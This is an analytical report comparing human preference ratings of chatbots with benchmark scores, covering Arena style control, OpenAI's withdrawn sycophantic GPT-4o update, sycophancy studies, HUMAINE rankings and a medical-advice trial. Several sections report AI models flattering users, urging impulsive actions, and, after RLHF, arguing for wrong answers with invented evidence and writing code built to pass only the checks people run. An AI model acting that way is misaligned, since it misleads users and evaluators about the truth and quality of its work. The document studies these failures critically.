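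| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in the Arena-Hard score from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent equals about 205 points on Arena's rating scale. The MMLU score fell by 2.1 points and then recovered most of the loss. The final difference of 0.6 points could be chance, so the Arena data seems to have greatly improved the model's Arena-Hard score and left its MMLU score roughly unchanged.

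*The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one test without becoming better in general. MMLU scores alone can't establish overfitting. InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 also gained far more in preference than on knowledge tests, and at least part of InstructGPT's gain was a real improvement in following instructions. The Arena conversations may have taught the Cohere model to answer ordinary requests better, which MMLU would not measure. Showing that the gain was specific to Arena would require a preference test with prompts from another source.

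LMArena makes a different objection, that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model's rating on the live site would rise as much. Arena-Hard usually tracks Arena's rankings closely for models not trained specifically for it, but the connection may be weaker for a model tuned on the same kind of prompts.

The two sides also dispute open models' share of the data, though their counts nearly agree. LMArena says that open models account for 40.9 per cent of the site's activity and accuses the paper of reporting only 8.8. The 8.8 per cent covers only models whose training data and code are public as well as their weights. The paper reports another 29.7 per cent for models with only open weights, for a total of 38.6.

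### Adjusting the ratings for style

Arena's organisers had been working on the influence of style since August 2024, when Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a method called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the ratings: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

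P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Here β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters give that feature. The program estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes. For length,

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length gives 20 extra tokens more weight when the answers are short. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

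Suppose, hypothetically, that the weight on length is worth 200 rating points. An answer three times as long as the other answer has a z₁ of 0.5, which gives it a 100-point advantage. A model that always writes such answers would have to win more than 64 per cent of its contests for the method to rate it above its opponent.

Length had much more influence than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In April 2025, the month Llama 4 was released, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds.

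Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on observational data and can't fully separate style from quality. An answer that includes its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so the adjustment can take away credit the answer deserves.

Style control would also have done little to expose the copies of ChatGPT. It corrects for differences in style between two answers, and the copies' answers had nearly the same length and formatting as ChatGPT's. With every z close to zero, the formula would correct very little, and any votes that raters gave a false answer because of its confident tone would still count.

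### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would no longer allow what Meta did. The public ranking includes only models that people can use. To have a score listed at an early release on Arena, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

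Arena's policy also accounts for luck by marking the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The Arena changelog dates this label to September 2025, when the site also began to discard votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also recommended that Arena publish every private score permanently and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, suggesting three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test as many variants as the site has room for and see the results privately, and Arena still gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. A company can therefore still choose or train a model for its appeal to Arena's voters, as long as it releases the same model to everyone.

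### When the benchmark is the better guide

When raters prefer a model whose benchmark scores have not risen, the benchmarks may have failed to measure a real improvement, or the raters may have missed a weakness. It was reasonable to conclude that benchmarks had failed to measure InstructGPT's improvement, because users could see that it did what they asked and GPT-3 often did not. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT had visibly improved in the same way. But raters also judged them roughly equal to ChatGPT, missing the gaps in factual knowledge and programming that the benchmarks correctly showed.

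The difference is what people can check before they vote. Anyone can tell whether a model wrote the soup recipe they asked for or replied in the wrong language, but few people can tell whether a confident paragraph about reinforcement learning is true. When voters can't check the answers, a flat benchmark score is a good reason to doubt a rise in the ratings they give.

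## GPT-4o in 2025: an update users liked and OpenAI withdrew

People can miss factual errors when they rate an answer, and they may also rate it highly because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had done well in automatic tests and pleased the users who tried it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic.

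### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

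OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made the model more sycophantic still. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

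Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the new version, based on measures including thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was weak confirmation, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and did not check whether the model flattered ordinary ones.

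The only warning came from expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company had to choose between good results and a few testers' unease, and it released the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

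OpenAI has not published the update's benchmark scores, so we can't tell whether any of them rose. We know only that no automatic test score fell far enough to stop the release.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. It promised to make users' long-term satisfaction count for more in training.

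### How ratings teach agreement

Suppose a user plans to resign by sending an angry email to the whole company. A careful answer advises waiting a day, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main reward signal scores the careful answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs signal, the total rewards are

careful = 1.0(1 − w) + 0.6w
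flattering = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The two are equal when *w* is 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers the careful answer.

A small difference in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Under InstructGPT's training formula, without the pretraining term, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in reward / β). The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the table, β is 0.05 and the starting model gives the flattering answer 10 per cent of the time. All the numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

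| Weight on thumbs | Reward, careful | Reward, flattering | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 86% |

If raters modestly prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings can therefore produce a model that agrees most of the time. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and each user may have an understandable reason for their rating.

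### When training raises approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown the same process on questions with known answers. The researchers tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of this model with a reward model built from Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs rely on a few simple tests.

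The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the answers, without telling them which came from the tuned models. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
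| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved of the tuned models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the second reading experiment, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes with both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's code. After tuning, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought to run.

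When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A current model trained with correctness rewards may therefore not repeat the earlier result. But no program can check advice on matters such as a quarrel or a resignation, so developers still depend on someone's judgement there.

### How people rate sycophantic advice

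Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how such advice affects people when the model takes their side. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

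In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

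These figures compare sycophantic advice with advice that condemned the user, not with balanced advice. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Users may therefore have rated the second version lower partly because it condemned them whatever they said. Nobody had judged who was right in these private conflicts, so some users may have deserved the support. The researchers left out a neutral version because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

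In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, all given the same instructions on tone. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another model to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

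In a second experiment, 1,364 people either used one of these models for 12 conversations over three weeks or had no model to use. Those with the sycophantic model kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group), though the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory. The steady ratings are a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, because a sycophantic model may do well on that too, at least over three weeks.

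### A fault that both kinds of measure can miss

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches OpenAI's situation. Naveed and Fain used system prompts to make four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, the ordinary model, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. They tested all four on MMLU-Pro, and on TruthfulQA with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

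| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

MMLU-Pro scores barely changed, because its questions don't involve a user who wants a particular answer. Satisfaction ratings were lower for the version that best kept to the truth than for the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. A developer would therefore not have learned from either measure that accuracy under pressure had fallen from 60 per cent to 9 per cent.

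People rated the policy discussions but not the factual questions, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer false answers. The objective version may also have seemed colder, since the prompts changed the model's manner as well as how much it agreed with users. A developer might be able to improve that version's ratings without losing accuracy by making it more tactful.

GPT-4o's sycophancy could be measured, but only by a test designed to find it, in this case a standard benchmark with an arguing user added. A higher score on ordinary benchmarks does not show that a model is free of sycophancy, and among the 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' study, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic. One sycophancy test may not be enough either. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated users in 94 per cent of replies, but when given both sides of the same conflict,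 the more sycophantic version told both people they were in the right 63 per cent of the time and the milder one 41 per cent.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI promoted the new model for better results on software engineering benchmarks and fewer invented facts. Many users, however, complained that it lacked GPT-4o's personality and the rapport they had with the older model. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so these users missed a different version of GPT-4o.

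Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October, chief executive Sam Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for those who wanted it. OpenAI later said feedback about the old model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could still use it through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Fortune*, described another user revolt, partly over the newer model's comparatively cold personality.

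No published figure shows how many people objected. OpenAI said that by early 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is at least half a million people if OpenAI still had at least the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because free users could no longer choose it. It includes everyone who chose GPT-4o, whether or not they had complained.

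Studies of the protest count posts, and one person can write many. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and found that about 15 per cent mainly described experiences with GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and of practical dependence, such as work built around the model, in 13 per cent. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that 78.4 per cent of Japanese posts from just after the switch expressed attachment, compared with 38.2 per cent of English ones. These samples include only people who chose to post about the change, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT's users in general.

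Some of the complaints were about usefulness, so users were not simply demanding flattery. One user found GPT-4o more creative than GPT-5, and another said its sudden removal hurt their business. Software engineering benchmarks would not measure either loss.

### Approval and what people want on reflection

OpenAI overrode its users' ratings in April and gave way to their complaints in August. Whether either decision was right depends partly on how much a rating shows about what someone wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF reflects genuine preferences, that it often shows very little. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

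They looked for the same behaviour in two sets of ratings collected for alignment research. In one, a rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, a rater gave the highest possible harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and the lowest to a reworded version of it. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of the pairs in the first set and 36 per cent in the second. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

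Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings probably reflect real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about questions of values and emotional support, where, for example, a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. But an inconsistent rating doesn't show that the person would want something else on reflection. If people form many of their preferences only when asked, they may have no settled reflective preference to discover. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to trust ratings less, but no better guide to what people want.

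The main objection to looking beyond users' ratings is that it is paternalistic. Adults may want comfort more than criticism, and they usually know their own circumstances better than a software company does. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Ibrahim and colleagues' results partly support this view. The people who chose the sycophantic model mostly valued feeling understood and did not claim to be getting better advice, so they seem to have known roughly what they were choosing.

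Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have understood less. They often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and mentioned its objectivity about as often as people talking to the disapproving version did. Someone who mistakes agreement for an independent opinion has not made an informed choice to be flattered. Ratings may also conflict with what people say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI, so a developer who follows the ratings may be overriding that wish. Sycophantic advice about a quarrel can also affect the other person, who may never get an apology and had no say in which model was used.

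The charge of paternalism also fits OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August better than its withdrawal of the April update. Nobody had asked for the April update, which OpenAI gave to everyone without announcing it, so withdrawing it took away nothing users had knowingly chosen. The August removal took away a model that people had built work and habits around. OpenAI can address much of that complaint by letting users choose a warmer tone, without offering a model that gives up a correct answer whenever the user objects.

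## Whose preferences: ratings from 23,404 people compared with benchmark rankings

The users who wanted GPT-4o back had different tastes from those who were content with GPT-5, and a single rating for each model averages over both groups. Arena's ratings also come only from people who choose to visit the site. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that instead recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, to compare 28 models.

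The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to participants for online studies. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* presents the HUMAINE leaderboard to AI labs and promotes the company's participant pool. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples provide information that benchmarks and open voting don't. It has published the ratings, so others can check the analysis, but it has not published the conversations.

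### How HUMAINE weights people and counts ties

Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant picked the better model or called a tie on four qualities: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and trust, ethics and safety. The participant also chose an overall winner. The study collected about 24,000 of these comparisons.

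Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from each group so that even small groups would have enough data. Their statistical model extends the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each language model a general strength, plus a small adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. To get the overall ranking, they average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in census data.

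Suppose a model is 0.2 stronger than usual among people over 55, 0.2 weaker among people under 35, and no different among those in between. With equal numbers in each group, the adjustments cancel out. If the over-55s are 40 per cent of the population and the under-35s 25 per cent, the model gains 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.03. The full formula also scales the adjustments down by a fixed factor. This weighting corrects only for the characteristics in the formula. If people who do paid online studies are more comfortable with chatbots than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, that bias remains.

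Unlike Arena, HUMAINE treats a tie as a third possible outcome. If η is model A's advantage over model B, and ν is people's tendency to call a tie on the quality in question, then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z,

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν. The table shows what happens when A has an advantage of 0.5. The values of ν are those at which two equal models would tie 10 or 65 per cent of the time, the tie rates that HUMAINE found for the overall winner and for trust.

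| Question | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall winner (ν = 0.22) | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Trust, ethics and safety (ν = 3.71) | 28% | 62% | 10% |

In both rows, 73 per cent of people who choose a side prefer A. A high tie rate does not change which option they favour, but it leaves far fewer votes to estimate the preference.

### First in preference and 13th on HELM

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models. It had also come first of 27 in the initial release, Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), on 16 September 2025. Arena's voters broadly agreed, placing it joint first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025. The two sites agreed less about other companies' models. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* reports that OpenAI's best model came 8th in HUMAINE's first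 release and the two Claude 4 models came 11th and 12th. On Arena, a slightly newer Claude shared first place.

Petrova and colleagues contrast Gemini's first place with its rank on HELM, the collection of automatic tests, where they say it "currently ranks a modest 13th". They call this a dramatic disparity between technical accuracy and human preference, but they do not date the ranking or say which of HELM's several leaderboards they mean. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the main leaderboard for general ability in 2025 was HELM Capabilities, which combines MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IF-Eval, a mathematics test and WildBench. Its latest release is from 24 November 2025, so if the 13th place comes from that leaderboard, it is no more recent than that date. The comparison cannot be updated using HELM because the project went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford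 CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

Other benchmark rankings from 2025 put the model much higher. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* places it 3rd of 120 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the June version led a range of tests. Those rankings agree closely with the human preferences. Still, one model's rank is weak evidence. A correlation across all the models on both HELM and HUMAINE would have been more informative, but Petrova and colleagues do not report one.

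The contrast became clearer as the model aged. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked 5th of 51 models, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. On Epoch AI's index it has fallen to 96th of 240. The lists contain different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but people still liked its answers after many models had overtaken it on benchmarks. Part of the appeal may be superficial. When Prolific adjusted the ranking for flattery, length and unjustified confidence, as scored by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to 10th, the largest fall in the top ten.

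### Why most ratings of trust were ties

Participants called a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, leaving about 8,400 votes that favoured one model, compared with about 21,600 on the overall winner. Prolific first suggested that the leading models had reached a similar standard of safety, or that the question often did not apply. The second explanation is more convincing. Safety tests find large differences between models, as they did between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but ordinary conversations rarely reveal them. About 72 per cent of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport, technology and cooking. Comparing two models' recipes, for example, does not show how either would respond to someone planning a crime.

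A rough calculation shows that such votes can reveal little about how models handle harmful requests. Suppose one model helps with 5 per cent of harmful requests and another with 50 per cent, and one conversation in 100 includes such a request. The safer model will refuse while the other helps in about 48 per cent of those conversations, or roughly one in 210 of all conversations. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, with an average of 63 comparisons each, so raters comparing two such models would see this difference an average of 0.3 times.

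The trust votes that were not ties are also hard to interpret. The trust question combines reliability and transparency with ethics and safety, so a vote may reflect a wrong fact or a missing source. Prolific found that a single general impression explained 65 per cent of the variance in the five ratings, so someone who likes an answer will tend to mark it as more trustworthy too. The trust ranking also changed between releases. Grok 3 was slightly ahead in the first release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in the later paper.

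VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reports a rise from 16 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages show how often each model ranked first on trust across demographic groups, not what share of users trusted it or how often it causes harm.

After adjusting for each model's overall strength, Prolific found that people slightly favored sycophantic answers. When one answer was one standard deviation more flattering than the other, an otherwise even contest became about 53 to 47 in its favor. The advantage was about twice as large, 56 to 44, for an answer that did more to achieve the user's goal. A language model scored both qualities, so the exact figures are uncertain.

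Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust and safety in scenarios designed to bring up these issues, such as requests for high-stakes advice, so that people would have something to judge.

### How far age groups disagree

Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people over 55 it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, ranking first among those over 55 in both countries.

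Some of this movement is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. The average shift of 2.8 places is also well below the average difference between two unrelated rankings of 28 models, which is (28² − 1) / (3 × 28), or 9.3 places. If the shifts are roughly normally distributed, an average of 2.8 implies a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 between an age group's ranking and the overall one. Age matters to someone choosing between two leading models for older users, but the age groups mostly agree about which models are good and which are poor.

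Age is even less useful for predicting how an individual will judge. In its 2026 update, Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 per cent of the differences in how people judge, such as how many of the four qualities affect their choice. This finding is more credible because it runs against Prolific's commercial interest in selling demographically balanced samples. But Prolific also says that these characteristics shift the rankings of whole groups.

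Age can explain very little of the variance in votes even when younger and older people rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose 55 per cent of younger people prefer model A to model B, and 45 per cent of older people do. If the groups are the same size, age explains 0.05² / 0.25, or 1 per cent, of the variance in votes. Someone who knew a voter's age could guess the vote correctly only 55 per cent of the time. But with 1,000 votes from each group, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is small enough to show that the groups' rankings differ.

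### Rankings for 115 individual users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, out of 13,383 users in an early set of Arena conversations. They ranked the 20 models separately for each person, using only that person's votes and leaving out any model the person had not tried. They then compared each ranking with the one based on everybody's votes.

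Gârbacea and colleagues compared individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking, using two rating methods. With Elo ratings, which change after each vote, the average Spearman correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43. With Bradley-Terry ratings, which are fitted to all of a user's votes at once, it was 0.04. They suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. They conclude that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

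The difference more likely comes from how the methods handle very few votes. The average user in the study wrote 59 prompts. If each prompt produced one vote, each of the 20 models took part in about six contests. Suppose a user saw model X once, and it won, while model Y won five contests and then lost one, all against average opponents. Under Elo, every model starts at 1000 and a single vote moves it by at most 32 points, so X ends at 1016 and Y at about 1054. Bradley-Terry estimates the strengths that make the votes most probable. Because X never lost, a higher estimate always fits the votes better, so its rating rises indefinitely unless the program limits it. Without such a limit, X ranks above Y because of one vote.

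Each user's Elo ratings start equal and use only that user's votes, so smoothing pulls the models towards a tie rather than towards the overall ranking. Smoothing therefore cannot have created the agreement with other users, and the correlation of 0.43 must come largely from the user's own choices. Both methods used the same votes, so the drop to 0.04 comes from the difference in calculation and is poor evidence that people's preferences are unrelated to those of other users.

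Even 0.43 understates the agreement, because so few votes make any individual ranking unreliable. By the formula for the standard error of an Arena rating, 347 / √n, a rating from six contests has an error of about 142 points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 120 points, a user who agreed with the crowd completely would be expected to show a correlation of only

120 / √(120² + 142²) = 0.65.

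For a user with 25 votes, the figure is 0.48. Dividing 0.43 by 0.65 gives an estimate of about two thirds for the true average correlation, which could be higher because most users probably cast fewer votes than the average. These estimates are rough and depend on the assumed 120 points. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero. A better test would randomly assign everyone's votes to 115 simulated users and measure how far the real users' correlations fell below theirs.

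They also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of the user's prompts. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, this cut the error by 35 per cent for Elo and 12 per cent for Bradley-Terry. But they measured the error on only 18 users, the same 18 they had used to choose the design of the prediction models, so the improvement may not carry over to new people.

Other evidence suggests that some individual differences are real. Movva (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, reports that giving each rater separate weights for subjective features of an answer improved predictions of their choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in their data to causes other than carelessness, such as vague requests and differing tastes in style.

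### When one ranking cannot fit everyone

Suppose half of a model's users want short, direct answers and the other half want long explanations. They rate three models out of ten:

| | Model A (brief) | Model B (medium) | Model C (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want short answers | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Users who want long answers | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Model B has the highest average rating, although neither group likes it best. A developer who trains towards the average will produce more models like B, which is both groups' second choice.

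No benchmark could predict both groups' preferences, because it gives each model only one score. The groups' rankings are exact opposites, so a benchmark with a correlation of 1 with one group must have a correlation of −1 with the other. In general, if two groups' rankings have a correlation of *r*, the highest correlation that a single ranking can have with both is

√((1 + r) / 2).

This is 0 for opposite rankings, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 0.95 when *r* is 0.8. HUMAINE's age groups are near the upper end of that range, so their disagreements would not prevent a benchmark from matching all of them fairly well.

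Even a benchmark that reproduced Arena's overall ranking perfectly would match individual users' preferences only as well as that ranking does. The average correlation would be about two thirds, if the estimate from Gârbacea and colleagues' data is right.

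## Medical exam scores and help given to the public: a randomised trial

Arena votes and ratings from a recruited public record which answers people like, but not whether those answers helped anyone. Help is easier to measure in medicine, because doctors can agree on the right answer in advance and researchers can check whether someone who used a chatbot reached it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. The three models did well on medical licensing exam questions, but people who consulted them did no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

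### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. A participant who named at least one condition from the combined list was marked correct.

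In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The text also describes the patient's studies, habits and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

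### Accurate models, inaccurate users

The team also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. In each of the three groups that used the models, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent.

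| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |

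The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded roughly 45 to 48 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a gain of 4 or 5 percentage points from any one model.

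Every group in the trial had some help, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbots were useless. They did no better than the NHS website, which is a good source.

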